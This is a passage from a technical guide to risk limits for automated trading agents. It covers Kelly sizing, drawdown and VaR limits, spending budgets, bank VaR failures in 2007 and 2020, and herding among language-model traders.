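Value-at-risk (VaR) limits add up in a similar way. Twenty agents with a VaR of 250 dollars each have a combined VaR of 5,000 dollars if their results move together, and about 1,120 dollars (√20 × 250) if the results are independent and normally distributed.

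### The Kelly stake

An agent with a ceiling on losses still needs a way to decide how much to put into each trade. The best-known rule is the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956. It sets each bet at the share of the account that makes the account grow fastest over many repeated bets.

Maximising the average gain would be a poor substitute. Thorp (2006) points out in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* that an agent with that goal should bet its whole account whenever the odds are in its favour, and will then almost certainly go broke.

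Take a contract that costs q dollars and pays 1 dollar if an event happens, which it does with probability p. If the agent spends a share f of its account on the contract, a win multiplies the account by 1 + f(1 − q)/q and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Because results multiply from one bet to the next, long-run growth depends on the average logarithm:

growth = p × ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f).

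Growth is highest where a small change in f makes no difference to it, which happens when

p(1 − q) / (q + f(1 − q)) = (1 − p) / (1 − f).

Multiplying this out leaves f(1 − q) = p − q, so the Kelly stake is

f = (p − q) / (1 − q).

If p is no greater than q, the agent should not buy.

### What a wrong estimate costs

The formula requires the true probability, but an agent has only an estimate. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, the agent estimates the probability at 60 per cent, and the true probability is 55 per cent. The agent stakes 0.1/0.5, or 20 per cent of its account, when the right stake is 10 per cent. The table shows a 10,000 dollar account over 100 such bets.

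| Stake | Growth per bet | Account after 55 wins | Account after 50 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the agent's full Kelly stake) | −0.01% | 9,860 dollars | 1,300 dollars |
| 10% (the right stake) | 0.50% | 16,500 dollars | 6,050 dollars |
| 5% (a quarter of the agent's stake) | 0.38% | 14,550 dollars | 8,820 dollars |

An agent with a 55 per cent chance of winning each bet can expect 55 wins in 100 bets, but it has about an 18 per cent chance of winning 50 or fewer. Thorp shows that, when bets are small relative to the account, an agent that stakes c times the true Kelly amount (the stake that maximizes long-run growth) gets about c(2 − c) of the best growth. Staking twice the Kelly amount therefore removes essentially all the growth, while staking half of it keeps about three quarters.

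This asymmetry is the reason to use fractional Kelly, which means staking a fixed fraction of the amount the formula gives. According to Xia and colleagues, most trading systems that use Kelly sizing stake only a fraction because the full stake is so sensitive to estimation error. Thorp expects estimated edges to be too high more often than too low, partly because people find them by searching past data and partly because a method that works attracts competitors. The estimate also takes a long time to check, because the agent would need about 380 resolved bets of this kind before the 95 per cent margin of error on its win rate shrank to 5 percentage points, the gap between its estimate and the truth.

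Fees reduce the right stake further. The agent prompt in *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a framework for testing trading agents on past markets, gives Kalshi's fee for an immediate trade as 7 per cent × price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents on a 50 cent contract. The fee raises the contract's cost to 51.75 cents, which lowers the right stake from 10 to 6.7 per cent and the stake the agent would choose from 20 to 17 per cent. The prompt also includes a guideline to keep each position to 20 per cent of the account or less. An agent that had overestimated its edge could follow that guideline and still stake more than twice the right amount.

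The Kelly criterion is more dangerous when a contract is likely to pay out. *Long-term capital growth* (Maclean, Thorp and Ziemba, 2024) names very large wagers as the criterion's main disadvantage. If a contract costs 90 cents and the agent puts the probability at 95 per cent, the agent stakes half the account. If the true probability is the 90 per cent implied by the price, the account shrinks by about 2 per cent per bet on average. An agent that is certain of an outcome stakes everything, whatever the price, and loses the whole account if it is wrong.

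A large simulation suggests that full Kelly betting can lose nearly all of an agent's money even when its forecasts are more accurate than the market's. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) tested several betting rules on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models of events on Kalshi and Polymarket. For five leading forecasters, a rule that buys contracts in proportion to the gap between forecast and price returned between 7 and 39 per cent. The paper's comparisons imply that full Kelly returned about −100 per cent for four of the five, including two whose forecasts were more accurate than the market's. They imply a gain of roughly 1,250 per cent for the fifth, but the interval is too wide for the estimate to be informative. The simulation assumed that the agents' trades did not move prices.

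### From a tolerable fall to a fraction

Thorp also gives a formula for the chance that an account ever falls to a share x of its starting value:

chance = x^(2/c − 1),

where c is again the stake as a multiple of the true Kelly stake.

| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly | Quarter Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best growth | 100% | 75% | 44% |
| Chance of ever being down 30% | 70% | 34% | 8% |
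| Chance of ever being down 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Chance of doubling before halving | 67% | 89% | 99% |

These figures assume that the agent knows its edge exactly, prices move without jumps, the agent adjusts its position continuously at no cost, cash earns no interest, and there is no time limit. Over a fixed number of bets, the risk is lower but still large. In an example of 700 independent bets, each with a 14 per cent advantage, *The capital growth theory of investment part I* puts the chance of losing more than half the money at 8.4 per cent with full Kelly and 1 per cent with half Kelly. One full Kelly run reduced 1,000 pounds to 18 pounds.

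If an agent has overestimated its edge twofold, its actual risk is one column to the left of the one it chose. Bets it meant to size at half Kelly are full Kelly, which carries an even chance of losing half the account at some point.

Price jumps can do more damage than the table suggests. For shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Thorp calculates a full Kelly position of 6.2 times the account. He calls it inadvisable because the S&P 500 fell 23 per cent on one day in October 1987. At that leverage, a fall of just over 16 per cent would wipe out the account.

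An owner can also work backwards from a tolerable loss. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, take a statement such as "the chance of ever being down 30 per cent must be under 10 per cent" and find the stake with the highest growth that satisfies it. They first calculate

λ = log(0.1) / log(0.7) = 6.46,

and then require that the average of (account multiplier)^(−λ) over the possible results of one bet be no more than 1. For the 50 cent contract with a true probability of 55 per cent, the condition is

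0.55 × (1 + f)^(−6.46) + 0.45 × (1 − f)^(−6.46) ≤ 1.

The largest stake that satisfies the condition is 2.7 per cent, or 269 dollars on a 10,000 dollar account. This is roughly a quarter of the Kelly stake and keeps 47 per cent of the maximum growth. The condition also limits the chance of ever losing half the account to about 1 per cent.

Busseti and colleagues prove that the limit holds if the bets are independent and all have the same known odds. If the agent estimates the probability of winning at 60 per cent when it is 55 per cent, the method returns a stake of 5.4 per cent. By Thorp's formula, the chance of ever being down 30 per cent is then about 38 per cent instead of 10 per cent. The owner can allow for this error by using a deliberately low estimate of the edge or by adding a hard cap that doesn't depend on the estimate.

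### The Raven-Agent replay

Few studies have compared sizing rules on the same forecasts from a working agent. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did so with Raven-Agent, which traded on Polymarket. A language model can supply Raven-Agent's probabilities, but ordinary code chooses the trades, sets their size and enforces a stop-loss, a drawdown halt, and caps per trade, per event and overall. The researchers took 59 archived decisions to open a position and replayed them under five policies, with identical forecasts, prices and times. They used the market price to value contracts that had not yet settled.

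| Policy | Trades | Total staked | Return on stake | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars on every forecast above the price | 58 | 580 dollars | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Same trades, stake proportional to the edge | 58 | 580 dollars | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| 10 dollars if the edge is above 5 points | 48 | 480 dollars | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| 10 dollars on trades that pass Raven's filters | 42 | 420 dollars | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
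| Raven's filters with quarter Kelly stakes | 42 | 820 dollars | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

The edge here is the agent's probability minus the price. Raven's filters reject a trade if the data is old, confidence is low, there are too few buyers and sellers, or too much money is already bet on the same event.

The second row shows the clearest result. Staking more where the agent disagreed most with the market made the loss five times larger, so the agent was often most wrong where its edge looked largest. Its forecasts were poor overall. Their Brier score, the average squared error of a probability, was 0.329, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering "50 per cent" every time, so a sizing formula that relies on them can't be expected to make money.

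It is therefore odd that quarter Kelly made a profit, since it also stakes more on larger edges. The filters explain part of the profit, because they removed 16 trades on which the first policy had staked 160 dollars and lost about 42 dollars. But the remaining 42 trades still lost money overall with 10 dollars staked on each, so the profit came from changing the stakes. Wang and colleagues do not separate the effect of the Kelly formula from that of the caps that reduced some stakes, so either could be responsible.

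The interval for the last row excludes zero, and the return stayed between 12.7 and 19.0 per cent whichever single trade the researchers left out. Both checks treat the trades as independent, but a calm month could have made many of them pay off together. In one archived run, the agent's three final picks were all bets against dramatic events, two of them in March markets for oil and bitcoin. A larger replay of 132 trades returned 5.9 per cent, with an interval from −4.5 to +16.1 per cent. It used 10-dollar stakes throughout because the earlier account had been about a hundred times larger, so it doesn't test the sizing rule. The study gives good reason to distrust large edges but only weak evidence that quarter Kelly is profitable.

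Even a quarter of the Kelly stake can be large. In the oil trade, the agent put the chance that oil would stay below 100 dollars at 82 per cent, while the contract cost 34.6 cents. The full Kelly stake was 72.5 per cent of the account, and a quarter of that was 18.1 per cent, or 1,812 dollars in the running case. An account staking that much grows only if the true chance is above about 40 per cent. One such trade could also lose six times the owner's daily limit, so the 300 dollar cap on event contracts should override the formula.

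### What a tight limit costs

*On Kelly Betting* (2017) gives an extreme example of how limiting drawdown slows growth. A bet gains 15 per cent of the stake with a probability of 95 per cent and otherwise loses 95 per cent of it. The account grows fastest when two thirds of it is staked, but the expected maximum drawdown is then about 90 per cent. Limiting that drawdown to 20 per cent reduces the stake to about a tenth of the account, and growth per bet falls from 4.0 to 0.9 per cent.

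A tight loss limit costs money by halting the agent when nothing is wrong. If the agent holds 10,000 dollars of shares with a daily volatility of 2 per cent, and halts when the account falls 300 dollars below its opening value, ordinary price movements will trigger the halt on about 13 per cent of days, or 34 days a year. This assumes that returns are normally distributed and all occur during trading hours. With a limit of 600 dollars, or a holding of 5,000, these halts happen less than once a year.

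Suppose the shares gain an average of 0.04 per cent a day, which is 4 dollars a day or about 1,000 dollars a year. If each of the 34 halts costs a day's gain, the owner gives up 136 dollars a year. If each halt also forces an extra sale and repurchase that together cost 10 dollars, the total comes to 476 dollars, almost half the expected profit. The owner would do better to halve the holding, or to freeze it instead of selling, than to keep paying for false alarms.

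The cost of a limit depends on whether the agent is profitable on average, since a limit that makes a losing agent trade less saves money. If the agent's policy was trained with a learned price on its budget, that price estimates how much more the agent would earn with a slightly looser limit. Owners of other agents have to learn this from the agent's results, which is a good reason to start with a tight limit and raise it later.

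### Raising a limit on a record

Suppose an agent completes n episodes without a breach. If episodes are independent and each has the same probability r of a breach, the chance of such a record is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for r gives the upper bound on the breach rate at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 3/n.

| Episodes without a breach | Breach rate could still be as high as |
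|---|---|
| 20 (one month of trading days) | 13.9% |
| 60 (about three months) | 4.9% |
| 300 (about 14 months) | 1.0% |
| 3,000 (about 12 years) | 0.1% |

A good first month is therefore very little evidence that breaches are rare. With one breach in the 300 episodes, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent.

The owner has to count something the agent can do. If a pre-trade check refuses every order above the cap, the agent's own orders can never push its holdings over the cap, so a record without breaches shows only that the check works. It is more informative to count refused orders and days when the loss passed a warning level set below the halt.

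To decide how far to raise a limit, the owner can multiply the highest plausible breach rate by the cost of a breach. After 300 episodes without a breach, that rate is about 1 percent, so a breach cost of 500 dollars gives about 5 dollars per episode. Doubling the limit might double the breach cost to 1,000 dollars, and the owner would then need a total of 600 clean episodes to keep the figure at 5 dollars. Under this rule, the limit grows in proportion to the number of clean episodes. This is slow, but a month of small trades doesn't justify a much higher limit.

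Luck can also produce a clean record. Among twenty agents that each breach their limit in 1 per cent of episodes, about one will complete 300 episodes without a breach. An owner who promotes that agent has selected it for its luck, so the bound of 1 per cent no longer applies. Restarting the count after every breach until the agent completes 300 consecutive clean episodes has the same flaw, because even a mediocre agent will eventually have such a run.

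The formula also works only if the next episodes resemble the recorded ones, and raising the limit makes them differ. An agent that has always bought 100 dollars of a thinly traded token may never have moved its price, but an order for 5,000 dollars could. If the owner raises the limit in steps and restarts the count at each one, they can see how the agent trades at each size before putting much more money at risk.

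## Stationarity: which limits fail when conditions change

An owner who raises a limit after 300 clean episodes assumes that the next episode will resemble the last 300. The general form of this assumption, stationarity, is that the probabilities governing prices, costs and responses do not change over time. Stationary risk can still include bad days, as when a share falls by more than 5 per cent on one day in 200, year after year. If the frequency rises to one day in 20, a limit based on the old frequency is too loose, and the owner may find out only after losing money.

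### What can change

Volatility and correlation can change together. Suppose the agent in the running case holds 5,000 dollars of each of two shares, each with a daily volatility of 2 per cent. Their correlation is 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they move together. With normal returns, the one-day 99 per cent VaR is about 360 dollars. If volatility then doubles and the correlation rises to 0.9, the correct VaR is about 907 dollars, and the agent loses more than the old 360 dollars on about 18 per cent of days instead of 1 per cent.

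The terms of trading can change too. If the gap between buying and selling prices widens fivefold, a round trip in 5,000 dollars of shares costs 25 dollars instead of 5, and the daily budget of 100 dollars covers four round trips instead of twenty. A broker can also raise its margin requirement. An agent that holds 20,000 dollars of shares, half of them bought with borrowed money, can withstand a fall of one third when the requirement is 25 per cent. At 40 per cent it can withstand a fall of one sixth, and at 60 per cent the account is in breach even if the price has not moved.

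Other traders adapt, so a strategy that profits from their mistakes earns less once they stop making them or competitors copy it. In advertising auctions, every bidder faces prices set by other bidders who are also adjusting their bids.

The market may also respond to the agent's own orders, which never happens when an agent trains on recorded prices. Suppose that buying 100 dollars of a token raises its price by 0.02 per cent and that the effect grows in proportion to the order. The agent pays about 1 cent extra on that order, because its average price is halfway up the rise. An order 50 times larger, for 5,000 dollars, raises the price by 1 per cent and costs about 25 dollars extra, which is 2,500 times as much.

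The agent itself can change when its provider replaces the model, its owner edits the prompt, or its memory fills with new notes. The market data would not show these changes.

### What each limit needs

The table runs roughly from the limits that need the fewest assumptions to those that need the most.

| Limit | What the owner relies on | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Solvency check | The agent can't spend money it doesn't have | The price and the account balance are correct |
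| Position cap | No order takes a holding above 5,000 dollars | The price is correct |
| Hard budget for trading costs | Costs stay within 100 dollars a day | Fees and price gaps are no larger than the program assumed when it approved the order |
| Leverage cap | The broker doesn't force a sale | Margin rules stay the same, and prices move slowly enough for the agent to sell |
| Stop-loss or halt | The loss stays near the threshold | Prices don't jump, the market is open and somebody is buying |
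| Kelly stake | The account grows, with a known risk of large falls | The agent's edge is still what it estimated |
| Trained spending policy | The money goes to the best opportunities | Opportunities and costs arrive as they did in training |
| VaR limit | The agent loses more than 250 dollars on one day in a hundred | Returns, correlations, liquidity, other traders and the agent's behaviour all match the data |

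Even a solvency check needs an accurate price. If a data feed is stuck at 50 dollars while a share trades at 80, the program approves a market order for 100 shares as a 5,000 dollar purchase, and the agent pays 8,000. A limit order at 50 dollars would prevent this because it wouldn't be filled.

Limits near the top of the table usually become less useful when conditions change, but they still hold. After trading costs rise, the budget still stops the agent at about 100 dollars. Limits near the bottom can fail without warning. If volatility doubles and the program still uses the old estimate, it will approve a position whose VaR it calculates as 250 dollars when the true figure is 500.

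### Spending a budget without knowing what comes next

A hard budget caps spending in any market, but it doesn't help the agent decide when to spend. Researchers study that problem as *bandits with knapsacks*. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose rewards it can learn only by trying them. The knapsack is a budget that the actions use up.

Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013), in *Bandits with Knapsacks*, assume that the environment does not change, so each action's reward and cost come from the same distribution in every round. They measure regret, the difference between an algorithm's expected reward and that of the best policy for somebody who knew the distributions. Leaving out logarithmic factors, regret is at most of the order of

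√(m × OPT) + OPT × √(m / B),

where m is the number of actions, OPT is the best policy's expected reward and B is the smallest budget. If the budget, the number of rounds and the best reward all grow a hundredfold, this bound grows only tenfold. The agent's shortfall as a share of the best reward therefore falls to a tenth. Badanidiyuru and his co-authors also prove that no algorithm can do much better.

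This guarantee no longer holds if rewards and costs can change arbitrarily. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2018) gives an example, restated here in dollars. An agent has 500 dollars for a week's trading costs and meets 1,000 opportunities, each of which costs 1 dollar. Each of the first 500 earns 50 cents after that cost. The other 500 either all earn 1 dollar or all earn nothing, and the agent can't tell which until it reaches them.

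If the agent spends x dollars in the first half, its total profit is 500 − x/2 dollars when the later opportunities are good and x/2 dollars when they are worthless. With perfect foresight, it could have earned 500 dollars in the first case and 250 dollars in the second.

| Spent in the first half | Profit if later opportunities are good | Share of the best | Profit if they are worthless | Share of the best |
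|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dollars | 500 dollars | 100% | 0 dollars | 0% |
| 250 dollars | 375 dollars | 75% | 125 dollars | 50% |
| 333 dollars | 333 dollars | 67% | 167 dollars | 67% |
| 500 dollars | 250 dollars | 50% | 250 dollars | 100% |

Spending more early helps in one future and hurts in the other. Spending about 333 dollars early earns the same share of the best possible result in both futures, so no rule can guarantee more than two thirds of that result. Choosing the amount at random doesn't raise the guaranteed average, because the profit in each future is linear in the amount spent early. More data of the same sort doesn't help either, because with ten times as many opportunities and ten times the budget, the shortfall is also ten times larger.

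Spending evenly, with 250 dollars in each half, guarantees only half of the best result. The ordinary pacing rules described earlier have this weakness because they are designed to spend the same amount in each round.

Keeping the two-thirds guarantee lowers average earnings if the owner has a useful forecast. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the later opportunities are good, saving the whole budget for them earns 300 dollars on average, compared with about 267 for the 333 dollar rule. In this example, spending everything in one half earns more on average under any forecast other than even odds, so the owner has to decide how much to trust the forecast.

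Immorlica and colleagues compare algorithms with a weaker standard, the best fixed mix of actions. A fixed mix acts at the same rate throughout, so it can earn only 375 dollars in the good future. By spending 400 dollars early, the agent can guarantee itself four fifths of what the best fixed mix would earn. They extend the example to show that, in the worst case, the ratio between the best fixed mix's reward and any algorithm's reward grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Their own algorithm nearly matches this limit. This kind of guarantee, called a competitive ratio, ensures the agent some fraction of the best reward, whereas a good regret bound guarantees nearly all of it.

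The fraction doesn't have to shrink if the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (Celli, Castiglioni and Kroer, 2022) presents an algorithm that guarantees a fraction equal to the average budget per round divided by the largest possible cost of one round. In the example this is 0.5 / 1, so the algorithm earns at least half of what the best fixed mix earns, apart from a term that matters less over many rounds. It also achieves low regret if conditions turn out to be stable, without being told which case applies.

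A tight budget weakens the guarantee. The agent in the running case has 100 dollars for 39 cycles, or about 2.56 dollars per cycle. If one cycle can cost 5 dollars, the ratio of that cost to the budget per cycle is about 2. With a budget of 20 dollars, the ratio is almost 10, so the guaranteed share falls to about a tenth. Thirty-nine cycles are also probably too few for the guarantee to mean much in practice.

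### Following a spending plan

Advertising platforms deal with predictable changes by forecasting them. According to *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025), companies such as Meta and Google typically give advertisers a spending plan that divides the budget unevenly over the day or week. A trading agent could have a similar plan that reserves more of its 100 dollars for the opening and closing hours.

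Stradi and colleagues prove that an agent with such a plan can again achieve low regret, even if rewards and costs change arbitrarily. The agent may depart from the plan in individual rounds but still cannot exceed its total budget. The regret bound is proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, divided by the smallest amount that the plan allots to any round. This bound is useless if the plan allots almost nothing to some rounds, so they also give a variant for that case. When the number of rounds grows a hundredfold, the variant's bound grows by a factor of about 32, compared with 10 for the original.

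The guarantee compares the agent only with strategies that follow the same plan. In the example with two futures, an agent whose plan spends all 500 dollars early earns about 250 dollars and has almost no regret by this measure, but it misses another 250 dollars if the later opportunities are good. With a plan, the difficulty is in forecasting those opportunities rather than in designing the spending rule.

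An agent can also compete with strategies that follow the plan only loosely. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) made this possible by restricting the comparison to strategies that pace their spending. Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning*, work out how loose the comparison can be. They add up each strategy's spending over time and find the largest gap, D, between its running total and the plan's. If the agent sees each opportunity's reward and cost before it decides, and can take a fraction of it, its regret is at most of the order of

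D × √(log F),

where F is the number of strategies. The number of rounds doesn't appear at all. If the agent sees rewards and costs only afterwards, the bound has an extra term that grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

Suppose one strategy takes every odd-numbered opportunity and another takes every even-numbered one. Their running totals never differ by more than 1 dollar, so an agent can do nearly as well as the better of the two over any number of rounds. In the example with two futures, spending everything early and spending everything late are each 250 dollars away from an even pace at the halfway point, so D is 250 and the bound is about as large as the profits. Braverman and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

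Their result suggests how an owner might write a pacing rule. A band of 15 dollars on either side of an hourly schedule lets the agent wait for a better price or act early. A band of 100 dollars on a 100 dollar budget wouldn't limit when the agent spends. The comparison doesn't always need a spending plan, however. *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* (2026) finds that a bidder with a budget can learn to bid in changing auctions where the winner pays its own bid, even when compared with a strategy that may also change over time.

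### Bank VaR in 2007–09 and March 2020

Two severe changes in conditions have tested banks' VaR. Campbell's *A VAR, VAR better thing?* says that banks reported a surge in exceptions (days on which the loss exceeded VaR) in the third quarter of 2007. The clearest evidence on the financial crisis comes from *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014), which studies the daily results of five large US banks starting in the early 2000s. The paper omits each bank's exact dates to protect confidentiality.

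Before June 2007, the banks had almost no exceptions, and their VaR was on average about twice as high as their results justified. After that, all five had exceptions on significantly more than 1 per cent of days, and the exceptions came in clusters. Over the whole period, four of the five had exception rates statistically indistinguishable from 1 per cent, so an owner who checked only the long-run average would have approved their models.

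The banks' estimates were slow to adjust. Most used historical simulation, with data that on average covered about three years and was about a month out of date. The method also responds weakly to new losses. In the earlier 500-day example, VaR was the sixth-largest loss, 450 dollars. A new loss of 900 dollars moves the old losses down one place and raises VaR only to 470. After four such losses, it is only 590.

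A faster method called GARCH estimates tomorrow's variance (volatility squared) as

constant + a × (today's return)² + b × (today's estimated variance).

A GARCH model raises its risk estimate the day after a large loss. When O'Brien and Szerszen fitted GARCH models to the banks' own results, the models had fewer exceptions in the crisis than the banks' VaR, and the exceptions did not cluster. The models still had too many exceptions, and sometimes overreacted to one very bad day. Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, also found that simple GARCH models outperformed the estimates of seven large international banks. The expected shortfall estimates that O'Brien and Szerszen tested also performed poorly in the crisis, understating the average loss on exception days.

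O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, report that the banks' VaR became too cautious again after the crisis. A limit that is too tight is also a problem, because it holds the trader back in calm years, when the risk is low.

*Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports 57 exceptions at nine systemically important US banks in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 per bank. A correct model would average about 0.6 per quarter. If exceptions were independent, it would produce six or more in fewer than one in 20,000 quarters.

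The researchers also ran standard models on simple portfolios over the same quarter. The last column below is for an equal mix of US shares, government bonds and corporate bonds.

| VaR model | Exceptions, S&P 500 | Exceptions, mixed portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 8 | 9 |
| Historical simulation, data a week old | 10 | 9 |
| GARCH, updated daily | 5 | 6 |
| GARCH, settings from 2019 | 6 | 9 |
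| GARCH, settings from 2019 and data a week old | 8 | 11 |

Abboud and colleagues conclude that unusual markets caused most of the exceptions, since even the best standard models did about as badly as the banks. That is a fair defence of the banks' staff, but an owner still wants the limit to hold in such a month.

The results also separate changes in volatility from changes in the rule that governs it. GARCH lets volatility rise and fall, but by a fixed rule. The estimated weight on the latest squared return, which is part of that rule, rose from 0.29 in early March to 0.39 by the end of the month. Suppose volatility had been 2 per cent and the market then fell 6 per cent. Leaving out the small constant, the early settings give a volatility of about 3.6 per cent for the next day and the later settings about 4.1. On a 10,000 dollar holding, VaR is about 827 dollars with the early settings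 and 947 with the later ones. The standard errors of the two weights are 0.07 and 0.11, so the rise could be partly chance. The difference between six and nine exceptions in the table is further evidence that old settings did harm, though it also comes from a single quarter.

Under US rules, the exceptions would have raised the banks' capital requirements by 3.3 billion dollars during a crash. Regulators excluded all exceptions between 6 and 27 March. Regulation Tomorrow (2020) reports that the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the increase. An owner who automatically tightens an agent's limit after each exception has the same problem, because the agent may have to sell when prices are worst.

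The banks made more from trading during the day than they lost on their opening holdings, but their VaR exceptions counted only the losses on those holdings. A trader who can react may do better than its VaR record suggests, but an agent loses that chance if a halt freezes its positions.

### A VaR that corrects itself

A program can adjust VaR according to how often recent losses exceeded it, instead of assuming that conditions stay the same. Gibbs and Candès (2021) describe a general method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Conformal inference turns any forecast into a range that contains the outcome with a stated frequency. The adaptive version widens the range after misses and narrows it after successes.

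Applied to VaR, the program keeps a working level a, which starts at the target of 1 per cent. It calculates each day's VaR at that level and updates it after the close:

new a = old a + γ × (1% − e).

Here e is 1 if the loss exceeded VaR and 0 if it didn't, and γ (gamma) is the step size, which Gibbs and Candès set to 0.005. The table shows three exceptions in a row for a 10,000 dollar holding, with normally distributed returns and estimated volatility fixed at 2 per cent.

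| Point in time | Working level | VaR |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000% | 465 dollars |
| After one exception | 0.505% | 514 dollars |
| After two | 0.010% | 744 dollars |
| After three | −0.485% | Infinite |

A negative level makes VaR infinite, so the agent can't hold the shares under any VaR limit. Each quiet day raises the level by only 0.005 percentage points, so the agent has to wait 97 trading days before it can hold any shares again. A smaller step avoids this, but the level then adjusts slowly. With γ at 0.0005, one exception lowers the level only from 1 to 0.95 per cent.

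Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run share of exceptions approaches the target whatever the market does. They assume nothing about returns. After T days, the difference between the two is at most

(the larger of a₁ and 1 − a₁, plus γ) / (γ × T),

where a₁ is the starting level. For a 1 per cent target this formula is very loose, but their proof also implies a tighter limit on having too many exceptions. The number in T days can't exceed 1 per cent of T plus (a₁ + γ) / γ. With the larger step this is 1 per cent plus three, so at most five exceptions in 250 days. With the smaller step, it is 23.

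The guarantee covers only the number of exceptions. An exception of 10 dollars changes the level as much as one of 5,000 dollars. The rule also tightens the limit only after a loss, and loosens it during long calm periods. After 250 days without an exception, the level has risen to 2.25 per cent and VaR has fallen to 401 dollars. The agent can then hold about 16 per cent more than at the start, perhaps just before a crash. The US banks' long-run exception rates were also mostly acceptable, even though nearly all their exceptions came in the crisis.

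This rule would especially favor an agent that sells insurance against rare disasters. The agent would have few losses, so the rule would keep loosening its limit until a disaster came.

Gibbs and Candès tested forecast ranges for the daily volatility of 12 shares. The ranges were meant to be right 90 per cent of the time, and the adaptive method stayed close to that rate over two-year windows, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae around the 2008 crisis, when a fixed method failed badly. These results support the method at a 10 per cent error rate. It would be much harder to show that it works as a 99 per cent VaR, because two years would contain only about five expected misses, compared with about 50 at 10 per cent.

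### When a shared limit makes everyone sell

A limit that protects one agent can change the market when many agents use it. Suppose 1,000 agents each hold 20,000 dollars of the same small company's shares, half of it borrowed, under a leverage cap that limits holdings to twice the agent's equity. If the price falls by 1 per cent, each agent has to sell 200 dollars of shares to stay within its cap, or 200,000 dollars in total. If every million dollars of sales lowers the price by 1 per cent, these sales lower it by another 0.2 per cent. That forces further sales, and the total fall comes to about 1.25 per cent.

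With 5,000 agents, the same 1 per cent fall forces a million dollars of sales, which cause another fall of about 1 per cent. The selling stops only when somebody outside the group buys. Each agent loses more because the others are also following their rules correctly.

An owner can reduce this danger by keeping the agent's leverage well below the cap. For example, an agent with leverage of 1.5 does not have to sell until the price has fallen by a third.

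VaR limits can have the same effect through volatility. A 250 dollar limit allows a holding of about 10,750 dollars when daily volatility is 1 per cent and 5,370 dollars when it is 2 per cent. If every program doubles its volatility estimate on the same morning, every agent at its limit has to sell half its shares. O'Brien and Szerszen cite the economists Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand among those who have suggested that VaR limits can feed back into markets in this way. But their own data gives this idea little support. The five banks' VaR rose together in the crisis, but it rose gradually, mostly because the banks all used methods that were slow to adjust.

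Agents may not have that accidental protection. A program that recalculates VaR before every order should have fewer exceptions than a bank whose data is a month old. It can also cause thousands of accounts to sell within the same few minutes.

In August 2007, several computer-driven funds with long and short positions in many stocks lost heavily within days, while the overall market moved much less. The usual explanation is that one large fund sold quickly and moved prices against others with similar positions, which then cut their own. Prices soon partly recovered, but too late for the funds that had already sold. The funds had little net exposure, so a cap on it would not have prevented the losses.

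### Traders that run on the same model

Customers who choose from a short list of language models may end up with agents that make similar mistakes. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested how such agents behave as a group. In their basic experiment, 20 copies of one model traded with each other for 20 periods. They repeated it with 14 different models and also ran markets of 24 agents divided between two models.

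Each agent started with 100 units of cash and 4 shares. Cash earned 5 per cent interest per period, and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal chance. The average dividend of 0.7 divided by the interest rate of 0.05 gives a share value of 14. This value stayed constant because the experimenters bought back all shares at the end, so any large price rise above 14 was a bubble.

The agents based their price forecasts too heavily on recent returns. They also tended to sell shares that had gained and keep those that had lost, a habit of human investors known as the disposition effect. They followed their stated forecasts much more closely when trading than human investors usually do. During bubbles, the agents' written reasoning included plans to follow rising prices and ride the bubble.

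Copies of a model did not all act identically. They traded more when their forecasts differed more, and every trade needs a buyer and a seller. Their shared bias is more worrying for an owner than exact imitation would be, because if most agents expect a recent rise to continue, they may all reach their position caps just before it ends. Their tendency to hold on to losing shares is also a reason not to rely on an agent's instructions to enforce a stop-loss.

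Prompts designed to suppress particular biases made bubbles significantly smaller, while prompts designed to amplify them made bubbles larger. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could use prompts as guardrails. But a popular prompt could also push thousands of agents in the wrong direction, and an owner who edits one sentence of a prompt may change how the agent trades.

The markets were simulated, and agents could not borrow or sell short, so no margin rule could force a sale. The experiment supports the idea that language-model agents share tendencies that can move prices, but it doesn't measure how often agents in real markets would sell together.

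### Agents outside their training period

A trained agent that hasn't changed can still fail if the market differs from the one it learned in. After its training period, the options market maker described earlier had smaller tail losses than the standard hedge when markets fell but larger ones when they rose.

To test for this, a researcher has to use training data that all comes before the test data. If the researcher assigns days at random, the agent might train on 12 March 2020 and be tested on 13 March, during the same crash. Of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues examined most closely, only 50 reported a split that respects time order, and only 48 reported controls for survivorship bias, the error of testing only on shares that are still listed today. An agent that buys after every large fall looks much safer if the test leaves out companies that went bankrupt.

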